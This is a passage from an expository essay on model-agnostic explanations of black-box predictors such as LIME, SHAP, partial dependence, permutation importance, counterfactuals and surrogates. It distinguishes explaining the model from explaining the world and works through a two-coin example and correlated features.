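# Model-agnostic explanations of black-box predictors: do they explain the model or the world?

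## What is a black-box predictor, and what can be opaque about it?

A black-box predictor is a trained model that returns an output for any input, but whose workings are secret or too complex for anyone to follow. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate whether a scan shows a tumour. Analysts can explain these models from the outside with methods such as LIME, SHAP, partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations. They feed inputs to the model, record the outputs and work out which inputs mattered. The literature calls these methods model-agnostic because they need nothing else from the model and so apply to any model.

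It is less clear what the results are about. "Income mattered most" could be a statement about the bank's software or about what separates borrowers who repay from those who don't, and it can be true of the software but false of the borrowers.

### How a predictor comes about

Most predictors of this kind come from supervised learning. A developer collects past cases, each of which pairs a list of features x (the input variables) with an outcome y. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses a bank's risk assessor as an example: the features are the income, age and home address of earlier applicants, and the outcome is whether they repaid on time. A learning algorithm then searches a large family of functions for one whose outputs lie close to the recorded outcomes. With n past cases, and a loss L that grows with the size of an error, the algorithm looks for the function f that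 makes the average loss

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

as small as possible. This search is the training, and the function it ends with is the fitted function f. Given the features of a new applicant, f returns an estimate of the risk. Developers usually test f on cases that they kept out of the training.

The data-generating process is the real process, including causes and chance, that produces the features and the outcomes. For the bank it includes wages, layoffs, rents and illness, and also the bank's own earlier decisions, since only people who got a loan can repay it. Training only requires f's errors to be small, so f need not resemble this process. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives the example of a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier fitted to them might label everything orange a basketball, and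 it would score well even on new pictures from the same source.

The function f can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term for both. Zednik points out that developers choose f's architecture and learning algorithm, but training sets its parameter values. Even a developer who looks up every value may not understand f, because the parameters interact nonlinearly. A secret function need not be complicated. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how complex its formula is.

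Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a model that fits in a few lines. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS. An algorithm found these rules in data, and anyone who reads them knows exactly how the model reaches its predictions.

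### Explaining a model from outside

Someone who can't read f may still be able to submit chosen inputs and record the outputs. Model-agnostic methods need only this query access. Probing the model is easiest when it doesn't change between queries, always returns the same output for the same input, and costs little to run. An investigator can then vary one feature while holding the others fixed and see how the output changes.

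Such an explanation is post hoc, meaning that it is produced after training and does not change the model. Lipton (2016), in the preprint of the same essay, separates two questions that people tend to conflate, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?" Transparency, in the sense of Rudin's short list of rules, answers the first question. Post-hoc explanations often do not, but they may still be useful. Lipton compares them to the reasons people give for their own decisions. Nobody inspects the brain that made the decision, and the process that produced the reasons may be distinct from the one that produced the choice.

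Post-hoc explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A local explanation covers one prediction, or a small region of inputs around it (why did this applicant get a high risk score?). A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs (how does the score change with income across applicants?). The two can look quite different for the same model. If a lender's model relies heavily on income for applicants in their twenties and ignores it for retired homeowners, income will have no weight in a local explanation of a retired homeowner's score but will rank high in a global explanation.

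### Seeing salt and adding salt

To separate claims about the model from claims about the world, we also need to distinguish observing from intervening. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, take this distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrate it with the questions "what if I see salt in the water?" and "what if I add salt to the water?"

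Suppose people put 100 pans of water on the stove of a shared kitchen over a month. Forty are for pasta, and the cooks salt 36 of those. The other 60 are for eggs or tea, and the cooks salt 4 of those by mistake. Cooks always set a colander by the sink when they plan pasta, and only then. There is therefore a colander for 36 of the 40 salted pans, so a visitor who sees salt in a pan can expect a colander with 90% probability. For unsalted pans, the probability is 4 in 60, or about 7%. This is an association, meaning that the outcome (a colander) varies with the feature (salt) as people observe them. It is usually written as P(colander | salt) = 0.9.

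Now the visitor salts every pan. There are still 40 colanders for the 100 pans. Setting a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, is called an intervention and written do(x). Here P(colander | do(salt)) = 0.4. This differs from P(colander | salt) because the plan to cook pasta leads to both the salt and the colander. A common cause that makes two variables vary together is called a confounder.

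A predictor fitted to the kitchen data, with salt as its only feature, would return about 0.90 for salted pans and 0.07 for unsalted ones. Switching salt from on to off would therefore lower the output by 83 percentage points. This drop is a causal fact about the predictor, since changing the input changes the output. It also correctly summarizes the association in the kitchen, but it is useless as advice to somebody who wants a colander.

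We can estimate the association just by watching the kitchen. Facchini and Termine explain that working out the effect of an intervention from the same observations also requires hypotheses about what causes what, which researchers usually draw as a diagram. Here, the diagram would have one arrow from the plan to the salt and another from the plan to the colander. Pearl's scheme has a further level for counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if the cook had salted a pan that went unsalted. Answering these also requires more than the observations.

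### Jack's diagnosis

A case from the philosophical literature on machine learning shows how easily people confuse explaining a model with explaining the world. A diagnostic algorithm diagnoses a patient called Jack with a rare disease. He has no outward symptoms and does not fit the usual profile, and the treatment is aggressive and possibly dangerous. Jack and his doctor, Jill, are both perplexed. They ask the company that licenses the software why it produced this diagnosis, and the company replies that the algorithm is very accurate.

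Someone who asks "Why this diagnosis?" may want to know what in the algorithm's training data and parameters led from Jack's record to this output, or equally what is physically happening in Jack's body that amounts to having the disease without showing it.

Suppose Jill obtains query access. She lowers the heart rate in Jack's record, leaves the rest alone, and the diagnosis disappears. She now has at least part of an answer about the algorithm, which is that its output depends on the heart rate, given the rest of the record. She has learned much less about Jack's body. The heart rate may be a stand-in for some unmeasured mechanism that drives the disease, as the salt was a stand-in for the cook's plan. It may also be so closely tied to other entries in the record that no living person could have the lower value and keep the rest, though the algorithm still returns an output for that combination.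 Both problems remain even if the algorithm's predictions are always right.

Which question matters depends on what Jack wants to know. If he suspects that his race influenced the result, he needs to know about the algorithm, even if it matches the biology badly. If he and Jill trust the result and wonder whether the algorithm has found a marker that doctors have overlooked, they need to know about the disease. The explanatory target is the thing an explanation should be true of, together with the question it should answer about that thing. As in the kitchen example, a question about the disease can have an associational target (how does the disease vary with heart rate among patients?) or a causal one (would the risk of disease change if a drug slowed the heart?).

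Jack's two questions correspond to two kinds of ignorance. *Opacity of the model* is not knowing what a predictor computes or why it gave an output. *Opacity of the world* is not knowing how the features and the outcome are related in the data-generating process. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that authors use "opacity" sometimes for properties of AI systems and sometimes for people's state of knowledge. Jack's case suggests the second use. Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, likewise calls a system opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time, when that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. The company's engineers may understand a formula that Jack has never seen, and a specialist may know physiology that Jill doesn't.

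Either opacity can occur without the other. Facchini and Termine imagine a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations in the genome cause a disease. If she has a small decision tree that predicts the disease from the mutations, she can follow every branch and still not know how the mutations cause it. Facchini and Termine conclude that she will find the tree as opaque as a deep neural network, since neither explains the mechanism. It seems more accurate to call the tree transparent and the disease opaque. Linear models can be transparent in the same way, since anyone can read their coefficients. Lipton notes that the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Whichever features are used, a reader can know exactly what the model computes, but would be unwise to base a decision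 about vaccination on the coefficient's sign.

A gas at constant pressure is an example of the opposite case. Its volume grows in proportion to its absolute temperature (Charles's law), and physicists can explain why from the motion of molecules. Facchini and Termine note that a machine-learning system could easily infer this law from a large enough sample of data. If the system is a neural network with a million parameters, its workings may be impossible to follow, but physicists would still understand gases just as well.

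Often both opacities are present, and they are easy to confuse. Boge, a philosopher of science, opens a paper with a January 2020 remark about AlphaFold, the neural network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. The remark came from a staff member of Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins. The staff member wrote that it is very difficult to work out what concepts the network is learning, which is opacity of the model. AlphaFold had made it easier to predict structures without directly adding to anyone's understanding of how sequence relates to structure, and that missing understanding is opacity of the world.

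### Where the existing classifications fall

Several authors have sorted opacity into kinds, and most of them focused on the machine. Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), traced the opacity of spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems to three sources. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, wrote about scientists who depend on large computations, and distinguished three levels at which a person can know a program. Boge used the terms how-opacity and what-opacity for deep networks, and Boge and Mosig returned to them in *Put it to the Test*. Facchini and Termine tried to cover users outside computing as well. The last column of the table shows how all these categories relate to the division between model and world. "Link" marks those that concern how the model relates to what it models.

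| Source | Category | What a person does not know | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Corporate or state secrecy | What the owner conceals | Model |
| | Technical illiteracy | How to read what is in plain view | Model |
| | Characteristics and scale of machine learning | How the algorithm works, even with access and skill | Model |
| Creel | Functional | Which algorithm the program carries out | Model |
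| | Structural | How the code realises that algorithm | Model |
| | Run | What happened in one run, on particular hardware and data | Model |
| Boge and Mosig | How-opacity | How training changes the network's function in response to data | Model |
| | What-opacity | What the network has learned | Link |
| Facchini and Termine | Access | The structure and functioning of the training data, the training procedure or the learned model | Model |
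| | Semantic | What the stored information and the steps of inference mean | Model, bordering on link |
| | Link | Causes, mechanisms or laws that the model fails to convey | Link |

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise and asks about the last of Burrell's sources, the opacity that troubles even skilled people with full access. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register 600 million collision events each second and sorting algorithms keep about 100 of them. Some of the physicists fear that with deep learning they would be unable to reconstruct why an algorithm threw an event away. Transparency at all three of Creel's levels would remove that fear. She also wants transparency for the sake of scientific explanation, so her purpose extends to the world, but understanding the algorithm, the code and the run is still understanding a computer, and how particles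 behave is a separate question.

It is open to dispute whether what-opacity concerns the model alone or also its link to a particular phenomenon. Boge and Mosig hold that what-opacity can occur without how-opacity, since someone might know in detail how training adjusts a network and have no idea what the network has found in the data. They also hold that what-opacity concerns the link to a phenomenon, because the open question is what the network has found out about that phenomenon. They contrast this with a quotation from Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, for whom understanding how a network works means understanding how the model behaves in general, apart from any target. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "what". To know what a network has learned about cancer, someone needs to know both that it responds to a certain texture in tissue images, which is a fact about the network,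 and that this texture is typical of tumours, which is a fact about tissue.

Facchini and Termine object that Burrell and Creel consider only the inner structure and functioning of AI systems, and overlook what people in other fields may need, such as the quality and format of the information that a system learns from data. Their own notion of link opacity is meant for scientists. A model is link-opaque when it conveys too little about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind a phenomenon for anyone to use it to explain or control that phenomenon. Emily Sullivan's "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to its phenomenon, is a closely related concept. Facchini and Termine also point out that access, semantic and link opacity are logically independent, although poor access to a model can cause the other two.

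Even link opacity is different from opacity of the world. Suppose the biologist's colleagues discover in the laboratory how the mutations cause the disease. She now understands the disease, but the decision tree conveys as little about the mechanism as it did before, so it is still link-opaque by Facchini and Termine's definition. None of the four classifications has a category for ignorance of the world as such, reasonably, since their purpose is to classify the opacity of computing systems. A method can therefore reduce opacity in most of the senses in the table and leave a scientist or a patient knowing no more about the disease.

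### Rudin and Lipton on what an explanation is for

Rudin writes that an "explanation" of a black box, as the field uses the word, is an understanding of how the model works, not how the world works. She still thinks the word is misleading, because many of the methods only show how predictions vary with the features, and she would rather call their results "summaries of predictions" or "trends". For high-stakes decisions, she recommends fitting a model that people can understand instead of a black box.

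Lipton leaves open what an interpretation should explain. According to the published version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an interpretation may be informative without shedding any light on the model's inner workings. Sometimes the real goal might be "to explore the underlying structure of the data", and the outcome the model learns to predict serves mainly to guide the search. For instance, a researcher might train a network to predict which patients relapse only to see which patients it treats alike. Boge and Mosig take the two authors to represent a narrow view of explainable AI, on which the task is to explain a model or its outputs, and a broad view, on which it is to explain things *to do with* a model or its outputs. They place their own work under the broad view.

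Rudin and Lipton are closer than the quotations suggest. Rudin came to readable models through a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. It mattered much more that the team could interpret the results, because they then corrected errors in the data and discovered false assumptions about how the data were generated. So Rudin too learned about the world by looking at models, though she could read hers.

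Lipton cautions that the associations in a fitted model are not guaranteed to reflect causes, since an unobserved cause may lie behind both variables. He thinks one might hope that interpreting a model suggests hypotheses, which scientists can then test by experiment. In the kitchen example, the structure of the data would include the 90% and the 7% but not the cook's plan. To find out whether adding salt leads to a colander being used, someone would have to salt some pans and see what happens.

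## What do the main model-agnostic methods compute?

Jill changed one entry in Jack's record and checked whether the diagnosis disappeared. Model-agnostic methods work the same way on a larger scale. Each has one rule for choosing which inputs to submit and another for summarizing the outputs as, for example, a weight per feature, a curve or a sentence. The rules differ between methods, and so do the results, even for a model that everybody understands.

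A game with two fair coins gives us a model small enough to check by hand. Somebody tosses the coins independently. The feature x1 is 1 if the first coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and x2 records the second coin in the same way. The model predicts the payout as

f(x1, x2) = 10·x1 + 20·x1·x2.

Heads on the first coin adds 10. Heads on the second adds 20, but only if the first also shows heads. This is an interaction, which means the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

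| x1 | x2 | f(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 |

All four results are equally likely, so the average output is 10. The prediction to explain is the output of 30 at (1,1). The coins are independent, which keeps the sums simple. If the features were correlated, several of the methods would run the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, and analysts would have to decide whether to allow that.

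### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Even a very complicated f may be nearly linear close to a particular input, in which case a linear model can approximate it there. The procedure has four steps.

1. Split the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
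2. Switch off a random selection of components (delete the words, grey out the patches) and submit the altered input z to the model. Do this N times.
3. Give each altered input a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original input x. Ribeiro and colleagues use π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where the width σ controls how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model g to the outputs. Its inputs are the switches s (1 for a component left on, 0 for one switched off), and it minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(s))² over the N altered inputs. Only K components may have a nonzero coefficient.

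For the last step, Ribeiro and colleagues pick the K components with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit a weight for each by least squares. The user gets the K components and their weights. They tested LIME on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and gets 94% of held-out posts right. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

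With two coins there are only four possible inputs, so we can submit all of them instead of sampling. If they all get the same weight, the best linear fit with a constant term is

g = −5 + 20·x1 + 10·x2.

The slopes are 20 and 10. The fit is off by 5 at every point, and at (1,1) it gives 25 instead of 30.

Equal weights correspond to a very large σ. With σ = 1 and Euclidean distance, the weights are 1 for (1,1), about 0.37 for each of its two neighbours and 0.14 for (0,0), and the slopes become 24.6 and 14.6. As σ shrinks towards zero, the slopes approach 30 and 20, which are the drops in the output when one coin turns to tails and the other doesn't change. For the same model and the same input, the second coin's slope can therefore be almost anything between 10 and 20, depending on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses.

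LIME needs the model and one input, but no recorded outcomes. The user must choose the components, what counts as switching one off, the distance, σ, N and K. Some choices of components rule out a good explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain. They suggest measuring how well g matches f on the altered inputs and showing the user the result. Sampling also adds randomness, since two runs submit different altered inputs, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists it among the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Larger samples reduce this variation but take longer. In 2016, 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

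### Shapley values and SHAP

The linear fit leaves 5 of the 30 points unexplained, whereas Shapley values always account for the whole prediction. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team members and the prediction is the winnings.

The calculation starts from a value function v(S), which gives the prediction when only the features in the set S are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define it as the average of f given the known features, and call the resulting Shapley values SHAP values. For the coins at (1,1):

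- Nobody has seen either coin: v(∅) = 10, the overall average.
- Only the first coin is known to be heads: the output is 10 or 30, so v({1}) = 20.
- Only the second coin is known to be heads: the output is 0 or 30, so v({2}) = 15.
- Both are known: v({1,2}) = 30.

We can reveal the coins one at a time, in either order. If the first coin comes first, the prediction goes from 10 to 20 and then to 30, so each coin adds 10. If the second coin comes first, the prediction goes from 10 to 15 and then to 30, so the second coin adds 5 and the first adds 15. Neither order is more natural, and the Shapley value averages each coin's contribution over both. The first coin gets (10 + 15)/2 = 12.5 and the second gets (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. These add up to 20, the difference between the average of 10 and the prediction of 30.

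For any number of features, with F the set of all of them, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain feature i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the features in S. The first is the share of all orders in which precisely the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee call the adding-up property local accuracy and combine it with two others. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other inputs. They show that, among explanations that are a sum of one term per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties.

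This uniqueness holds only for a given value function. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" and list three common ones. Marginal Shapley values replace the absent features with draws from reference data, regardless of the values of the present features. Conditional Shapley values draw the absent features from their distribution given the present ones. These two agree when the features are independent, as the coins are. The third option replaces every absent feature with a fixed reference value. If the reference is two tails, then v is 0 for the empty set, 10 for the first coin alone, 0 for the second coin alone and 30 for both. The Shapley values are then 20 and 10, which add up to the difference between the prediction of 30 and the reference prediction of 0. The earlier values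 of 12.5 and 7.5 add up to the difference between 30 and the average prediction.

The number of sets doubles with every feature, so 20 features already require about a million values of v. Software therefore approximates. Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic version, Kernel SHAP, is a LIME-style regression with a particular set of weights. With M features, a set of size s gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

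where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must pass exactly through both. For the coins, this forces the constant to be 10 and the two attributions to add up to 20. The two remaining sets pull the attributions towards 10 and 5, which add up to only 15. Least squares divides the missing 5 equally, and the result is again 12.5 and 7.5. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual weights, which its inventors chose by rule of thumb, do not give Shapley values.

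SHAP needs the model, the input and some reference data to fill in absent features. Like LIME, it doesn't need outcomes. It returns one number per feature, in the units of the prediction. The user chooses the value function, the reference data and the sample size.

### Partial dependence plots and individual curves

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction. A partial dependence plot, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced, is global: it plots the model's average output against one feature, or sometimes two. To compute it, an analyst takes a set of recorded cases, overwrites the chosen feature with the same value in all of them, leaves the rest of each case alone, and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other values gives a curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, write the estimate as

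(1/N) × [f(x_S, x_C1) + … + f(x_S, x_CN)],

where x_S is the value of the chosen feature and x_Ci stands for all the other features of case i.

The first coin's curve rises from 0 to 20, because the output is always 0 when x1 is 0 and is either 10 or 30, which average 20, when x1 is 1. The second coin's curve rises from 5 to 15. The right-hand ends of the curves, 20 and 15, equal v({1}) and v({2}) in the Shapley calculation, because a marginal value function is a partial dependence function evaluated at the input being explained.

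No actual toss produces the rise from 5 to 15. If the first coin is tails, turning the second one over changes nothing, and if it is heads, the output changes by 20. Goldstein and colleagues therefore proposed plotting a separate curve for each case instead of averaging them. For the second coin, these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves are a flat one at 0 and one that climbs from 10 to 30. The partial dependence curve is their average.

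Averaging can hide a feature's effect. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rises with a feature X2 when a third feature is positive, and falls just as steeply when that feature is negative. They fitted a boosted ensemble of trees to these data. The partial dependence curve for X2 was nearly flat, as if the feature hardly mattered, while the ICE plot showed one group of rising lines and one of falling lines.

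Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version in a well-known data set on Boston house prices. A random forest predicted the median home value of each census tract, and the average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat. To make the differences between tracts visible, they shifted all the ICE curves to start from the same point and coloured them by the average number of rooms. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in tracts where homes had many rooms and fall with age where they had few. At the right-hand edge of the plot, the curves differed by up to 14% of the full range of prices.

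Both kinds of plot need the model and a set of cases, but not the outcomes of those cases. The user chooses the feature, the values to try and the cases to average over. In the coin game, if the first coin landed heads in every chosen case, the curve for the second coin would instead rise from 10 to 30.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, measures how much a model's prediction error increases when an analyst shuffles the values of one feature across cases. The shuffled feature has the same values overall but no longer carries any information about the outcome.

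Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model f's reliance on a feature as the ratio e_switch / e_orig. Here e_orig is the expected loss of f on ordinary cases, and e_switch is its expected loss when the feature's value comes from a second, independent case while the outcome and the other features stay the same. The definition applies to any model. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the expected loss, and a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance if the model predicts that the outcome rises with the feature when it actually falls. Fisher and colleagues note that the difference e_switch − e_orig could replace the ratio in most of their results.

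Suppose the game pays out what f predicts, so the model makes no errors and e_orig is 0. The ratio is then undefined, and we have to use the difference. We use squared error as the loss. Swapping the first coin changes its value half of the time. When it does, the prediction is wrong by 10 if the second coin is tails and by 30 if it is heads, so the average squared error is ½ × (100 + 900)/2 = 250. Swapping the second coin also changes its value half of the time, but this changes the prediction only when the first coin is heads, and then the error is 20. The average squared error is ½ × ½ × 400 = 100.

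If the payouts instead scatter at random around f with a variance of 50, the losses after swapping are 300 and 150, compared with 50 before. The differences are still 250 and 100, and the ratios are 6 and 3. Noisier payouts would shrink the ratios but leave the differences the same, so anyone comparing importances across data sets should know whether they are differences or ratios.

Breiman shuffled the feature's values once. Fisher and colleagues average the loss over every pairing of one case's feature value with another case's outcome and remaining features, which makes 999,000 pairings for 1,000 cases. When that takes too long, they split the data in half and swap the feature's values between the halves. The user also chooses the loss function and whether to measure the loss on the training data or on held-out cases.

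People sometimes measure importance instead by deleting a feature, training a new model without it and comparing the errors. Fisher and colleagues object that this involves two models and doesn't measure how much either relies on the feature. In the coin game, the best model without the first coin has an average squared error of 125, and the best model without the second has 50, each half the corresponding permutation figure. A retrained model can make the best prediction from the remaining coin, whereas f still uses the swapped value as if it were real.

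### Counterfactual explanations

A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have granted the loan at £45,000. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In that paper, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model gave the score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have given the score p′ if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The statement is about the model's score, and the definition does not require knowing what causes what in the applicant's life.

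To find such a statement, Wachter and colleagues turn training around. The model stays fixed, and a computer searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises straying from the original input. The search starts again with a larger λ until the output is close enough to y′. In one of their examples, a network that estimates the risk of diabetes, the target was a score of 0.5 and the reported counterfactuals reach 0.51. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several of them.

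They recommend a distance that adds up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of the recorded values from their own median). A change then counts for less in a feature that varies a lot, and the search tends to alter few features. The formula needs adjusting for some yes-or-no features, because the median absolute deviation is zero when more than half of the recorded cases share one answer.

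An experiment on law students shows how much the choice of distance matters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, law school entrance exam (LSAT) score and race, and asked what changes would bring each student's prediction to the average. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With an ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two possible codes, the method raised the grade-point average to 8.4, about twice the highest average American universities normally award, and the LSAT score to 20.6. Grades vary over a much narrower range than LSAT scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance. With the recommended distance, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the LSAT score rose to 34.9.

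In the coin example, suppose the target is a prediction below 15. Turning the first coin to tails gives 0, and turning the second to tails gives 10. Either change is enough, and both are the same distance from the original input, so they are equally good explanations. If the target were exactly 10, only turning the second coin would work.

A reader who hears just one of the two might wrongly conclude that the other coin is irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues warn against the same mistake about race. For both black students in their table, the counterfactual changed their race as well as their LSAT score, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students didn't change their race, but their predictions may still have depended on it.

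A counterfactual explanation requires the model, an input and a target output, plus some data if the distance depends on the spread of the features. The user chooses the target, the distance measure and how many counterfactuals to report. The definition requires only query access, but the search that Wachter and colleagues ran also uses the gradient of f, which someone with only query access would have to estimate with extra queries.

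### Global surrogate models

A global surrogate is a readable model that imitates the black box over all inputs. To build one, an analyst collects inputs, records the black box's outputs, and trains a simple model to predict those outputs. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) list decision trees, rules and linear models as the kinds that researchers generally accept as readable. They use "fidelity" to mean how well such a model imitates the black box. Analysts measure fidelity the same way as accuracy, but they compare the model's predictions with the black box's outputs instead of the true answers.

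A linear surrogate for the coin game has the same formula as the equal-weights LIME fit, −5 + 20·x1 + 10·x2, because LIME with a very wide neighbourhood is a global surrogate. The surrogate's mean squared error against f is 25, and the outputs of f have a variance of 150, so the surrogate accounts for 83% of the variance. It predicts a payout of −5 for two tails, a value that f never outputs.

The best decision tree with a single split uses the first coin. It predicts 0 for tails and 20 for heads, accounts for 67% of the variation in f, and leaves out the second coin. If the tree can split a second time when the first coin is heads, it reproduces f perfectly. The user chooses the type of surrogate, its permitted size and the inputs on which it should match the black box, and in this example the permitted size alone determines whether the second coin appears in the explanation.

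Fitting a surrogate requires the model and a set of inputs. If the same procedure used recorded outcomes instead of the model's outputs, it would produce an ordinary predictor that could serve as an alternative to the black box.

### Why the answers differ

The table sets out what each method asks about the same f.

| Method | Question | First coin | Second coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-style fit, equal weights | Which linear formula best matches f on the inputs around (1,1)? | slope 20 | slope 10 |
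| Shapley values | How much did each coin add to the average of 10 to make 30? | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Partial dependence | What is the average output if every toss has this value? | from 0 to 20 | from 5 to 15 |
| Permutation importance | How much does the squared error grow if this coin turns into noise? | 250 | 100 |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that brings the output below 15? | heads to tails | heads to tails |
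| Surrogate, one-question tree | Which single question best predicts the output? | asked | not asked |

The methods disagree partly because they use different units. For the model 20·x1 + 10·x2, which has no interaction, a linear fit gives slopes of exactly 20 and 10, however the samples are weighted. The Shapley values at (1,1) are 10 and 5, because heads counts as 1 and the average flip is 0.5. Permutation importance is 200 and 50, because the loss squares the errors, so a coin with twice the effect gets four times the importance. These figures are consistent, and a reader who knows the formulas can convert one into another.

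The interaction term 20·x1·x2 adds 20 points that belong to neither coin alone. It contributes 5 on average and 20 at (1,1), and the Shapley calculation gives each coin half of the extra 15. As σ shrinks, LIME counts the full 20 towards each coin, since turning either one to tails loses all of it. The counterfactual search doesn't divide the points. The function f does not determine which coin "really" earned them. Sarpong and Commey make a similar point about attribution methods in general. They think it is usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct, because the answer depends on which formal properties a person wants an attribution to have. They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report the assumptions behind their attributions.

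The choice of method should therefore depend on what somebody wants to find out. Buchholz (2022) argues in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a method is suitable only relative to a topic, an audience and a goal. On his account, LIME explains predictions within one region of the data to a model's users, and counterfactual explanations show the people whose data the model processes how its outputs depend on its inputs. The contrast in topic seems overstated, since LIME also uses only inputs and outputs, but the advice is sound. Fisher and colleagues mention that importance measures can show which variables need precise measurement, and a counterfactual would be a poor guide to that, but someone who wants to know how to get a different result has little use for a figure of 250.

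Permutation importance is also the only one of the six methods that uses the actual outcomes. Suppose the game's rules change so that it pays 20 for heads on the first coin, whatever the second one shows, while the model stays the same. The model's average squared error is now 50. Swapping the first coin raises this to 250, but swapping the second leaves it at 50 because the payout no longer depends on that coin. The permutation importances are therefore 200 and 0, although f still jumps from 10 to 30 when the second coin turns to heads. The other five methods give the same results as before because f hasn't changed.

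## When features are correlated, should an explanation follow the model or the data?

The coins in the game were independent, so seeing one gave no information about the other. Most real features are correlated. For instance, applicants with high incomes tend to pay high rents. An analyst who wants to know what a lender's model would predict from the rent alone can fill in incomes from all applicants, or only from applicants who pay that rent. Her choice changes the explanation even when the model is trivial.

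### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Suppose a lender's score is the applicant's income, f(x1, x2) = x1. Rent, x2, is in the record but doesn't affect the score. We measure both in standard deviations from their averages and assume both follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. One applicant is one standard deviation above average on both, so the prediction to explain is f(1, 1) = 1. The average score is 0.

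Three of the four values of v are the same whichever way we fill in missing features: v(∅) is 0, and v({1}) and v({1,2}) are both 1, because income alone determines the score. Only v({2}), the expected score given just the rent, differs. If we draw incomes from all applicants, it is 0. If we draw them from applicants with this rent, it is 0.8, because their average income is the correlation times the rent. This calculation of the average is the simplest case of a formula that Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use for normally distributed features.

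| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v({2}), the expected score given only the rent | 0 | 0.8 |
| Income adds, if it comes first / second | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.2 |
| Rent adds, if it comes first / second | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0 |
| Shapley value of income | 1 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value of rent | 0 | 0.4 |

Both pairs of Shapley values add up to 1, and both are compatible with Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result. The conditional value of rent is always half the correlation, so the split between the two features approaches equality as the correlation approaches 1.

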